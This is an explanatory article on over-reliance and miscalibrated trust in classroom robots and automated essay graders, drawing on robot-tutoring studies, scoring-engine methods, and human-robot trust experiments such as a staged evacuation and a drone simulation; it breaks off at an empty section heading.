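# Over-reliance and miscalibrated trust in classroom robots and automated grading

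## What classroom robots and automated graders do, and what well-placed trust is

Over-reliance on a machine means accepting its output when the output is wrong. Researchers first studied it mostly in cockpits and factories, where people supervise automatic systems that work well nearly all the time. The same problem can now arise in schools, which use social robots and automated graders. Social robots are physical robots that talk, gesture and respond to people, and they serve in classrooms as tutors, fellow learners or assistants. Automated graders are programs that mark pupils' written work or comment on it. In both cases, a teacher or pupil receives a verdict, such as "this answer is wrong" or "this essay earns 4 out of 6", and has to decide whether to accept it.

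The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting the machine's output when it is right. A teacher who worries only about over-reliance can easily make this mistake instead. Which mistake is more likely depends a good deal on what the machine does and how it produces its output.

### Robots in the classroom

Most of the evidence on teaching robots comes from small trials. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, gathered 146 studies in which a physical robot trained people in a cognitive skill such as second-language vocabulary or mathematics. The 78 studies with a control group averaged about 62 participants each. In some trials the robot is a tutor that explains and drills. In others it is a peer that practises alongside the child, an assistant to the teacher, or a "tutee" that the child teaches, on the theory that explaining something helps the child learn it. The small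 robot Nao has been used in language lessons in Japan, South Korea and Europe and in coding classes, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robot 'Sally' set for classroom trial before privacy concerns halt project*.

In their meta-analysis, De Winter and colleagues report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of those scores. Compared with no training, robots had an effect of d = 0.75. Compared with a human teacher alone, a robot working beside a teacher had an effect of d = 0.88, which somewhat overstates the robot's advantage because those pupils had both a teacher and a robot. A robot on its own had an effect of −0.06 compared with a human teacher, which means that pupils learned about as much from the robot, at least on tasks narrow enough for a robot to teach. The Hindustan Times commentary misread the meta-analysis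 as showing that robots improved learning only when a teacher was present. The meta-analysis also included trials without random assignment, so none of these averages is very firm.

Speech recognition still fails often with young children and non-native speakers, so many experimenters use the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person controls the robot. A child who learns to trust the robot in such a trial is partly trusting the operator. Her trust may be well placed in the trial but not in a classroom where the robot runs on its own software.

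Few classroom robots are deployed outside research, and news from 2025 and 2026 shows that their purpose is unsettled. In rural upstate New York, the Salamanca school district approved nearly $60,000 for a seated humanoid nicknamed Sally, meant to answer high-school students' questions about robotics and programming. The district put the plan on hold after objections over pupils' data and the maker's ties to a sex-doll company, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher* (2026). The state's education commissioner also complained that the district had assured her the robot would deliver no instruction, yet a presentation to its own board described it as a "tutoring platform". People cannot judge how far to trust a machine until they know its task, which the officials in Salamanca had not settled.

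In San Diego, the charter network Altus Schools spent $500,000 on two Ameca humanoids that run on ChatGPT. NDTV's *Schools In US To Introduce AI-Powered Humanoid Robots As Teaching Partners* lists the robots' personas as a teacher, a wellness coach, a college and career planner, and a translator. Wayne Holmes, who studies AI and education at University College London, objected in the same report that there is no independent evidence at scale that such tools are effective or safe in classrooms.

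The University of Chicago's *does a robot need to pretend to be human?* describes a more careful trial in Chicago's public schools, where robots tutored pupils one to one in social and emotional skills. The 52 pupils were in three groups. One had a robot with invented feelings and a backstory, another had a robot that said plainly it had no feelings or friends, and the third had only ordinary lessons. Pupils in both robot groups learned the material better than those without a robot, and they often used more of the lesson's vocabulary with the robot that said it had no feelings. The reported results concern learning and don't show whether pupils believed one robot more readily than the other.

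These robots hardly assess pupils at all, if assessment means giving a mark that counts. None of the four San Diego personas involves marking, and Sally's job was to answer questions. Robots do lead drills and run quizzes, and a robot that runs a quiz usually has to tell a child whether her answer was right. This feedback can be wrong, but it seldom leaves a record. De Winter and colleagues excluded studies in which the robot itself asked the test questions or gave feedback on them, so their averages measure what pupils learned from robots, not how well robots judge answers. Part of the case for robots is that they do not judge pupils. Pupils report less anxiety about mistakes with a machine, and one student in an English-speaking trial was at ease because the robot was "just a toy". A robot that marked might lose that advantage.

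An Italian report, Tecnica della Scuola's *I robot umanoidi entrano in una scuola primaria*, describes a primary school that is also to have a humanoid robot as the teacher's "assistant". The robot will not read the children's emotions. For now, the machines that mark pupils' work are software programs without a robot body.

### How software marks written work

IBM brought out test-scoring machines in the 1940s, before teachers had desktop computers. Such a machine needs only an answer key to mark a multiple-choice test. Developers have found two main ways to mark paragraphs and essays, which have no answer key.

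The older of the two technologies is the automated scoring engine, which is software trained on human-marked answers to mark new ones as a human would. First, trained markers score a large sample of answers to one question, often with two markers per answer and a third to settle disagreements. The developers then turn each answer into numbers. Early engines used hand-picked features, such as length, range of vocabulary, grammatical errors, or overlap with the words of a model answer. Newer ones use a neural network that derives its own numerical summary of the text. A fitting procedure then adjusts the weights on these numbers until the engine's marks for the sample are as close as possible to the human ones. Finally, the developers run the engine on answers kept out of the training and compare its marks with the markers'.

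The usual yardstick for that comparison is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ w·O) / (Σ w·E), with w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here i is the human's mark, j is the engine's, and N is the number of points on the scale. O is the share of answers that received each pair of marks, and E is the share expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The squared term gives larger misses more weight. On a six-point scale, a miss by one point has a weight of 1/25 and a miss by five points has a weight of 1. Developers commonly compare the result with the kappa between two human markers, since people don't agree perfectly either.

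A scoring engine counts as right when it gives the mark the human markers would have given, so if the markers rewarded length, the engine will too. The kappa measures agreement on one question for one population of pupils. It is also an average, so a teacher with thirty scripts cannot tell from it which ones the engine got wrong.

The newer type of automated grader, the LLM grader, uses a large language model, which is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The model follows instructions to mark work or write feedback, usually from a rubric (a table of criteria with a description of each level of performance). The teacher or the software company assembles a prompt with the task, the rubric, the points available, the pupil's answer, and perhaps a few marked examples. The model then generates its response piece by piece, typically a comment under each criterion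 and a mark, and ordinary software extracts the marks and enters them in the gradebook.

The model does not need to be fitted to marked answers for a question before grading it, so a teacher can use it on a task she wrote the same morning. But she won't know how closely its marks agree with a human marker's unless she marks a sample by hand and compares. Most systems choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same script can receive different marks on two runs. A sensible comment also doesn't guarantee a sensible mark, because the model generates both as text and nothing ensures that the mark follows from the comment.

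*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 19 teachers in Washington State used a platform called Colleague AI in grades 8 to 12. Teachers set assignments and could have the platform draft a rubric. Pupils submitted 936 pieces of work, and teachers chose whether pupils could see the AI's comments and resubmit. The teachers then reviewed the output and returned their own feedback and grades. They often praised the written comments as a useful first draft, but they also reported problems with the scores. A marine biology teacher found that the tool had scored some pupils out of 20 and others out of 10, although the teacher had set the total at 10. An engineering teacher saw it take off points "for things not in the rubric". Some of an English teacher's pupils asked why such positive feedback came with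 such a low score.

Among the 13 teachers who returned the survey, 57% (weighted so that each teacher counted equally) judged the feedback clear and usable, while 18% called it incorrect or misleading. These few volunteers were helping to design the product, and the study did not compare the AI's marks with an independent standard, so it gives no error rate. It does show that the accuracy of a tool's comments can differ from that of its marks, so a teacher who has found the comments good has learned little about the marks.

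Hybrid scoring is meant to direct human effort to where the software is weakest. The engine gives each mark a confidence figure, such as the probability its model assigns to that mark. If the figure is below a threshold set by the testing agency, the answer goes to a human marker. Human markers usually also get answers that look unusual (very short, off topic or in another language) and a random sample to check the engine. The engine's marks stand for the rest. Texas marks written answers in its state tests in roughly this way.

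Sending low-confidence marks to people works only as well as the confidence figure predicts errors. Suppose an engine marks 1,000 answers, gets 100 wrong, and sends the 250 with the lowest confidence to people. If confidence had no relation to accuracy, those 250 would contain about 25 of the wrong marks. If the figure predicts errors well, they might contain 80, but the other 20 would still go out unchecked because the engine gave them high confidence. A usable figure is harder to get for an LLM grader. A developer can ask the model how confident it is, but the reply is just more generated text. A better test is to have the model grade the same script several times and send it to a person if the marks differ, though the model can repeat the same mistake each time.

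### Trust, reliance and the ways they part

Trust is a person's belief that a machine will perform well, while reliance is acting on its output. Researchers measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching what they do. People can rely on a machine they distrust, but the Washington pilot does not show whether its teachers did. They said that they distrusted the automated scores, and the platform's logs show that the AI marked a median of 92.2% of the submitted work per classroom. That figure counts the marks the software produced, although it is easy to mistake for a measure of reliance. Reliance would be the share of those marks that the teachers let stand, which Tian and colleagues do not report.

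The standard account of well-placed trust comes from a 2004 paper by Lee and See. *Overtrusting robots*, a research review by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, reports that Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. They treated overtrust as poor calibration between that attitude and what the system can do. Calibrated trust therefore matches the machine's accuracy on the task at hand. If an automated grader gives the right mark nine times in ten, a teacher with calibrated trust expects it to be right about that often, not every time.

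The words "on the task at hand" matter because a teacher may know how often a grader is right overall and still misjudge its reliability on individual scripts. This can happen if the errors cluster in, for example, the answers of pupils who are new to English. She would need to expect the grader to be right more than nine times in ten on most scripts, and much less often on those pupils' scripts. Aroyo and colleagues also distinguish trust in a robot's physical abilities from trust in the information it gives, which is nearly always the kind that matters in schools.

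Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, whose definition Aroyo and colleagues quote, define overtrust a little differently. A person overtrusts a robot when she misunderstands the risk of an action because she underestimates the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. The risk can be written as p × L, where p is the probability of a mistake and L is the loss from it. Suppose a grader gets 10 marks in 100 wrong, and a school uses the marks to sort pupils into sets for the next year. One teacher believes the grader gets only 2 in 100 wrong, so her p is too low. Her colleague knows the correct error rate but thinks the marks are for practice and won't be looked at again, so his L is too low. His trust is calibrated in Lee and See's sense, but he still overtrusts the grader by Wagner, Borenstein and Howard's definition. Telling him the error rate wouldn't help, because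 he already knows it and needs to learn how the school uses the marks.

Automation bias and automation complacency can both lead a teacher to accept a wrong mark. Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate calls for. A teacher shows automation bias if she reads an essay, has good evidence that it deserves a 5, but enters a 3 because the machine gave it a 3. She shows complacency if she enters the 3 without opening the essay because the last forty marks looked fine. Asking teachers to read more essays could correct only the complacency, since the biased teacher had already read the essay.

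A teacher who defers to the machine is not necessarily biased or complacent. Following the machine over one's own first opinion is not bias if the machine has the better record on that kind of answer, and checking only one script in fifty is not complacency if mistakes are very rare and easy to correct. Judging whether a teacher is complacent requires knowing the machine's error rate, and judging bias requires knowing the teacher's as well. Aroyo and colleagues define automation bias more loosely, as thinking technology more capable than it is. The narrower definition has the advantage that an experimenter can test it without knowing what people think, by giving them a machine's output and some conflicting evidence and recording which they follow.

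A teacher may move her mark towards a machine's score because of anchoring, the tendency for a first number from any source to pull a person's own estimate towards it. If she sees a 3 before she reads an essay, she may mark it lower than she otherwise would, and she might do the same if a colleague had written the 3. To distinguish anchoring from automation bias, an experimenter has to show some teachers the same number labelled as a human's score.

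The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm, typically after seeing it err, even where it outperforms people. For example, a teacher might see an automated grader make one absurd mistake and go back to marking everything by hand, even though she makes more mistakes than the grader does. Children have a related and generally healthier habit called selective trust, which means learning from informants who have been right and discounting those who have been wrong.

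Aversion and overtrust are both responses to evidence of error. According to Aroyo and colleagues, people ordinarily start with rather high expectations of an automatic system, see it fail, and lower their trust accordingly. Overtrust persists when a person does not notice the error, or notices it but does not adjust. A teacher can miss an error simply because she has no independent mark to compare with the machine's.

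### A hundred scripts

Over-reliance and under-reliance are easiest to see by counting. Suppose an automated grader marks 100 scripts and gets 90 right. Suppose also that each mark is either right or wrong, and that a teacher who overrides a mark either corrects an error or introduces one.

Teacher A accepts all 100 of the machine's marks, and 90 of them are right. Teacher B checks the marks and accepts 85 of the 90 right ones and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 4/10, the share of wrong marks she accepted, and her under-reliance is 5/90, the share of right marks she rejected. She corrected six wrong marks but changed five right marks to wrong ones. Although she caught most of the machine's errors, she ended with 91 right marks, only one more than Teacher A.

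Teacher B accepted 89 marks and overrode 11. Two more imaginary teachers, C and D, override exactly as many:

| Teacher | Right marks accepted | Wrong marks accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final marks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 90 |
| B | 85 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 5.6% | 91 |
| C | 79 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 12.2% | 79 |
| D | 89 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 1.1% | 99 |

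Teachers B, C and D each changed 11% of the AI's marks. That figure alone doesn't distinguish the teacher who corrected nearly all the wrong marks from the one who changed eleven right marks and no wrong ones. The over-reliance rate alone isn't enough either, because a teacher who overrode all 100 marks would have an over-reliance of zero but only 10 correct final marks. A study of teachers and automated graders has to report both rates.

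The arithmetic also shows when checking improves the marks. If the grader gets R marks right and W wrong, a teacher with over-reliance o and under-reliance u ends up with W(1 − o) − R·u more correct marks than if she had accepted them all. For Teacher B, that is 6 − 5 = 1. Whether her checking helps depends on how accurate the grader is. With the same two rates, she would gain about 14 correct marks if the grader got 70 out of 100 right, but lose about 5 if it got 99 right, because she would have only one error to fix and 99 correct marks that she might wrongly change.

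In real marking, an override may replace one wrong mark with another, and a mark that is off by one point does less harm than one off by four. B's overrides could therefore do more harm than good, despite her one extra right mark, if the five marks she spoiled were the larger errors. Counting right marks also requires that somebody knows the right mark. For an essay, that is usually the mark that several experienced markers agree on, and without such a standard nobody can calculate either rate.

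## The view that people follow machines they have seen fail

People usually trust an automatic system less after it fails, but they don't always rely on it less. Several researchers who study people and robots think it is common and dangerous for people to follow a machine's recommendations after watching it fail, even if they say they no longer trust it. If the researchers are right, a teacher who has found mistakes in an automated grader's work may still accept its wrong marks. The best-known evidence comes from a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

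### The evacuation experiment

Paul Robinette and his colleagues reported the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The 26 participants in the main part knew they would follow a robot and answer a survey, but not that there would be an emergency. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each of them to a conference room. According to Wagner's slides on the work, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, it led 13 people there efficiently and 13 by a roundabout route. On the roundabout route, a hidden researcher steered the robot into the wrong room and made it circle twice before it went on.

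While the participant sat in the conference room with the door closed, filling in the survey and reading a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, she saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. She could also have gone back to the doorway she had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 participants went where the robot pointed, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers had expected those 13 not to follow it.

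The researchers then tested worse failures on another 16 people. In some runs the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In others the robot failed during the emergency itself, pointing to a dark room with furniture across the entrance. Wagner's slides list only five people for an "immobilized" robot and six for the dark room.

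In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, so the follow-up groups must have contained 11 followers, the two who waited and the three who left. Everybody followed the robot only in the main experiment, though the claim is often repeated without that limit. In the dark-room group, most people did not take the safe way out, but some of them may have stood and waited, so most of the group did not necessarily walk into the dark.

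A later experiment suggests that the general willingness to follow was not a chance result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning in sessions with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. But their main result concerns following in general, and only the 2016 experiment compared people who had seen the robot perform badly with people who had not.

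That comparison is weaker than it looks. If 79% of people would follow a robot that had got lost, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about one time in twenty (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05). Everyone in both groups followed, so the experiment also cannot show whether the detour made anyone more reluctant.

It is also unclear whether the 26 people made a mistake. The robot in the main experiment pointed to an exit, and smoke filled the hallway they had come in by, so another way out was not an absurd suggestion. The robot's earlier failure was at a different task, finding a meeting room, and it eventually succeeded. Only the dark-room group received plainly bad advice, and according to Georgia Tech's account, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. The clearest evidence of over-reliance therefore comes from the six people in the dark-room group,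 and some of them did not over-rely on the robot.

### Random advice in a drone simulation

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used much larger samples and advice that was worthless by design. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and then with 423 adults online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph meant either enemies or civilian allies. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried.

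The participant chose, rated her confidence from 0 to 100, and heard the robot's opinion. She could then keep or reverse her choice before firing a missile or withdrawing. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and said the decisions were hers. It did not process the images. It agreed with her in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, whatever the right answer was.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their choice 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% of the time online. When it agreed, they almost always kept their choice. First choices were right in 72.1% of laboratory trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. Online it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy can fall this low because a person who reverses every choice is right only when the first choice was wrong, which online would have been 35%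 of the time.

The press account, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), rounds these results to about 70% accuracy for first choices and about 50% for final choices. The 50% figure covers only the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, participants kept nearly all their first choices, so their accuracy barely fell. If first choices were about equally accurate in both halves, final accuracy over all trials was roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online. Random advice still reduced accuracy meaningfully, but by about half as much as the press account implies.

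A little probability shows what kind of mistake the participants made. Let p be the chance that the participant is right and r the chance that the robot is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds in the participant's favour are

p(1 − r) : (1 − p)r

A person who disagrees with the robot should reverse her answer only if the robot's accuracy (r) is greater than her own (p). With p = 0.72 and a robot that guesses (r = 0.5), the odds are 0.36 to 0.14 in her favor, so she is right in 72% of their disagreements and should keep her answer. If the robot were right 90% of the time, she would be right in only 22% of their disagreements and should change it. Online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Reversing made sense given that belief, but their trust was badly calibrated.

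Participants had no good way to tell that the robot was guessing. It disagreed with them half the time, which ought to look suspicious to someone who is usually right, but a participant who thinks she is guessing herself expects that much disagreement with any robot, good or bad. Holbrook and colleagues also never told anyone which answers had been correct. The participants therefore never saw the robot fail, though people often cite the study as evidence that people keep deferring to machines they have seen fail. It shows how readily people defer when they have been warned that a machine is fallible but have no record of its performance.

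### Missed warnings and obeyed errors

Psychologists measured deference to machines in simulated cockpits long before these robots were built. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants did three jobs at once: they kept a target centred, managed fuel, and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to detect and fix engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. The first group caught about 33% of the faults the system missed, and the second caught about 82%.

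The people with the constant system had become complacent. The others seem to have stayed alert because their system was inconsistent and its lapses came in noticeable stretches. In a second experiment, people who had only the engine system to watch caught nearly all of the faults. People could evidently see the failures when they looked, so those in the first experiment missed faults because two other jobs competed for their attention.

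In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to prompt them, these participants responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% for participants who flew without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, participants followed it about 65% of the time.

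The missed prompts could be due to complacency, since a person waiting for a prompt may not be looking at the gauges. The obeyed instructions are closer to automation bias, because participants had better evidence in front of them and knew it was better. But some participants may also have followed the aid without reading the gauges, so an experimenter has to record where people look to tell complacency from automation bias.

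Robots can influence people's answers as well as their actions. Gaudiello and colleagues (2016), in *Trust as Indicator of Robot Functional and Social Acceptance*, asked 56 adults questions with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and recorded whether they changed their answers to match the robot's. Participants conformed more on perceptual questions, such as which of two objects was heavier, than on social ones, such as which item best suited an occasion, where only a few conformed. Aroyo and colleagues summarise the result more broadly as a tendency to conform, and add that this could be useful when a robot tutors a child. Judging an essay is arguably closer to the social questions than to the perceptual ones, so the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that people will adopt a machine's assessment of a pupil's work.

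Aroyo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues that fits the view better. A robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, some of which involved damaging property or revealing private information. Participants rated the erratic robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but were just as willing to do what it asked. The healthcare experiment in *"Who Should I Believe?"* (2025) had a similar result. A home robot gave people information that contradicted what they remembered, and many were still likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. How transparently the robot communicated made no difference.

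### Why people might go on following

The usual explanations are that people are uncertain or short of time, that they treat the machine as an authority, and that checking takes effort. Another explanation, specific to experiments, is that participants assume the experimenters will keep them safe.

People can defer to a robot even without time pressure. In the drone simulation, participants could look at the final photograph for as long as they wanted, and most still deferred. Uncertainty is a better explanation. Laboratory participants who reversed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. Online, the figures were 50 and 67. People also reversed more often when their first answer had been wrong, so their doubts were somewhat informative, but they still deferred far too often given that the robot was guessing.

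Georgia Tech's researchers suspected that their robot had become an "authority figure" in the emergency. Its label and lights may well have helped. Holbrook and colleagues tested a rival idea, that people defer because they think the machine is competent. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions, which suggests that perceived competence partly mattered. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and someone who has just let a robot change her mind a few times has a reason to call it intelligent. The ratings may therefore partly result from the deference.

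*The Development of Overtrust* proposes that people in danger may follow a robot partly to shift responsibility away from themselves. The evacuation experiment did not measure this. The idea seems at least as plausible for a disputed grade as for a fire, since a teacher who accepts the software's mark can say the software gave it.

The effort of checking explains the cockpit results well, especially since people caught the failures once they had nothing else to do. *"Who Should I Believe?"* also suggests mental laziness as a possible reason for following the healthcare robot, but the experiment did not test this. Effort may have mattered in the evacuation too. According to Wagner's slides, participants focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. Effort cannot explain the drone results, because the symbol had disappeared and participants had nothing left to check.

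The hardest explanation to rule out is that participants felt safe. They knew they were in a university experiment and could reasonably assume that nobody would let them get hurt. A person who thinks the fire is fake can follow the robot without risk, and following it is probably what the researchers want. Wagner's slides show low scores on a realism scale. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that staging a convincing emergency is difficult when people know they are in an experiment. They describe a virtual-reality version in which participants first practise leaving a building by any exit they like, so they know they don't need the robot. The paper presents only the design and has no results yet.

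One experiment avoids this problem because the participants did not know they were being studied. According to Wagner's slides, Booth and colleagues had a robot ask students to let it through a secure door soon after the students had received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in. They may have exaggerated their suspicions in hindsight. But as far as they knew, they had no experimenter to rely on, so it is hard to attribute all deference to a feeling of safety in the laboratory.

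A teacher may have a similar feeling about an automated grader, assuming that the district or the company has already tested it and that someone would have noticed if its marks were bad. That assumption is reasonable if someone has actually checked, but she often cannot find out.

### When people stop following

Robinette's own team found that people stopped using a robot after a single failure. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) put people in a virtual maze for two rounds and asked before each round whether they wanted a robot guide. Some robots went straight to the exit. Others took a 90-second tour of the maze or led the person to a corner with no exit and stopped. In one version, participants could earn a $1 bonus, which shrank after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the other, they had 60 seconds to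 "survive" a simulated emergency.

The researchers followed up participants who had chosen the robot in the first round. In each version, 60 of them had used a failing robot and 30 a good one. In the emergency version, only 31 of the 60 chose the failing robot again, while 29 of the 30 stayed with the good one. In the bonus version, 42 of the 60 chose the failing robot again, although 20 of those 42 did not report trusting it. The researchers worry about this kind of reliance without trust, but 12 of the 20 said they were curious, and the stake was a dollar. Their choices are weak evidence of how people would behave when the result matters.

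Everybody followed the robot through real smoke, but about half abandoned it in the virtual emergency. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests this is because people defer more when they feel they are in actual danger. That's possible, but in the virtual experiments, fewer people chose the robot when "survival" was at stake than when a bonus was. Other differences seem at least as important to measure. In the maze, the robot failed at the same task it was about to repeat, and its failure made the participant lose the round. In the building, the robot had wasted a minute or two on the way to a survey. The maze experiment also made people stop and decide whether they wanted a robot, while people in the building met one that was already pointing.

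People were probably sensible to abandon the maze robot, because they had learned that it was bad. But in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people also abandoned algorithms that were better than the alternative. In one task, participants predicted how well students on a business course would do. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's errors were much less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed less forgiving of the model's mistakes than of similar mistakes by people.

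Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one of their experiments, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate as advice, and could then revise their guess. Everybody received the same estimate, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Participants moved their guesses about 45% of the way towards the estimate when they heard it came from an algorithm, and about 30% when they heard it came from people. Because the estimate was the same, anchoring cannot explain the difference, though it may explain much of the 30%.

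The results conflict less once one compares what people had seen and what they had to decide:

| Experiment | What people had seen of the machine's errors | What they had to decide | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | One harmless detour, on another task | Whether to go where the robot pointed | All 26 followed |
| Virtual emergency | A failure on the same task that cost them the round | Whether to use the robot again | About half stopped using it |
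| Drone simulation | Nothing | Whether to change an answer | Most changed it |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Many forecasts beside the true results | Whether to stake their pay on the model | Many chose the person |
| Logg and colleagues | Nothing | How far to move an estimate | They moved further for an algorithm |

People mostly stopped relying on a machine when they had seen both its mistakes at the task in question and the right answer, and mostly followed it when they had no such feedback. The cockpit results fit this pattern, since people who missed a failure seldom learned that they had. I would not treat this as a general rule, because the experiments differ in many other ways and Salem's erratic robot shows that visible faults don't always reduce compliance.

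Visible errors on the same task also do not always have a lasting effect. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), robots made deliberate errors while helping people with bathing and feeding. Younger adults' trust in the bathing robot dropped at first and then recovered, although the errors continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed low. The experiment measured trust by questionnaire, so it does not show whether people would have kept using either robot.

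People's attitudes to AI also depend on the kind of judgement it makes. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies that compared attitudes to AI and to humans. People preferred AI only where they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for individual treatment. We would therefore expect a teacher to welcome a machine's grade on a spelling test more readily than on a personal essay. Gaudiello's results with iCub would suggest the same.

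Following a machine after one failure is not always a mistake. Suppose a teacher expects an automated grader to be right 90% of the time, and is as confident in that estimate as if she had checked ten marks and found nine right. If the next mark she checks is wrong, her estimate should fall to 82% (nine right out of 11). If she were as confident as if she had checked 100 marks and found 90 right, the same error should lower her estimate only to 89%. Two teachers who see the same mistake can therefore reasonably react very differently, so their response to one staged failure cannot show that either defers too much.

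### From the corridor to the classroom

The drone simulation resembles marking in the most important respect, since a teacher seldom learns the right mark. Uncertainty is also greatest for borderline work, where she may be most inclined to defer to the grader. The grader's agreement could also mislead her. In the drone simulation, people who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was random. A teacher who takes a matching mark as confirmation may be making the same mistake, unless she knows the grader is accurate on that kind of work.

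The machine doesn't need a body to have this effect. Holbrook and colleagues found no difference in influence between a life-sized robot in the room and a projection of it. Online, people reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid and 65.1% with a box-like machine that gave its verdict in a text box. Most automated graders present their marks in a similar way.

The cockpit experiments probably transfer to a teacher who reviews automated marks while she does other work. Participants missed failures when they had several tasks and the system behaved consistently, and a teacher has little reason to check the next script when the grader has been right on thirty in a row. But unlike a pilot, who has to respond to a fault when it happens, she can put a script aside and return to it later.

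The emergency conditions of the evacuation study don't apply well to grading. Teachers don't have to decide within seconds, in smoke, whether to trust a machine they met that morning. They use the same grader for months, so they can learn how it tends to mark if they check it against their own marking. They are also trained for the task, while nobody in the evacuation was an expert in leaving that building. Expertise may make people rely on a machine too little. Logg and colleagues found that national-security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Experiments with teachers, such as one in Greece that gave them a machine's marks to review, can test whether they behave like those professionals or like the drone participants.

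Nearly all of these participants were adults, and in at least one experiment children went along with robots' wrong answers where adults did not. Pupils can also usually answer fewer questions on the subject than the machine can, so they have less basis for doubting a wrong answer than the evacuees, who knew of a working door because they had come in through it.

Other people's behavior may influence whether someone follows a machine more than any feature of the machine does. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), a simulated crowd ran towards one exit while a robot guided the participant to another, and most participants followed the crowd. A teacher's willingness to override an automated grader might similarly depend more on whether her colleagues override it than on the errors she has seen.

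## The view that relying on automated marks is reasonable

Defenders of automated marking compare it with the marking pupils would otherwise get from teachers, who also make mistakes. If an automated grader is about as accurate as the teacher, accepting its marks saves her a great deal of time with little loss of accuracy. People in the drone simulation were wrong to defer to the robot because its advice was random, but automated marks are not random.

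Speed matters to pupils as well, since a comment on a draft is of little use after the final version is due. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* that essays take so long to mark that university students get few chances for feedback before the mark counts. *An AI marking case study* comes from No More Marking, a British company that sells AI-assisted assessment to schools. It describes an English teacher in Stratford-upon-Avon who took under 20 minutes to assess 26 pupils' articles and comment on each one using the company's system. The company estimates that traditional marking would have taken her at least four hours.

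Software can also be more likely than people to give the same essay nearly the same mark twice. In OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a Cambridge-led project, researchers had three large language models re-mark 100 essays over five days. Two gave identical marks at least 98% of the time, and the third did so 84% of the time. The researchers had set the models to minimise randomness, which a teacher using an ordinary chat window usually can't do. But Kay and colleagues used ChatGPT's ordinary web interface, and its overall marks for an essay typically varied by only one or two points out of 100 from run to run.

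### How often human markers disagree

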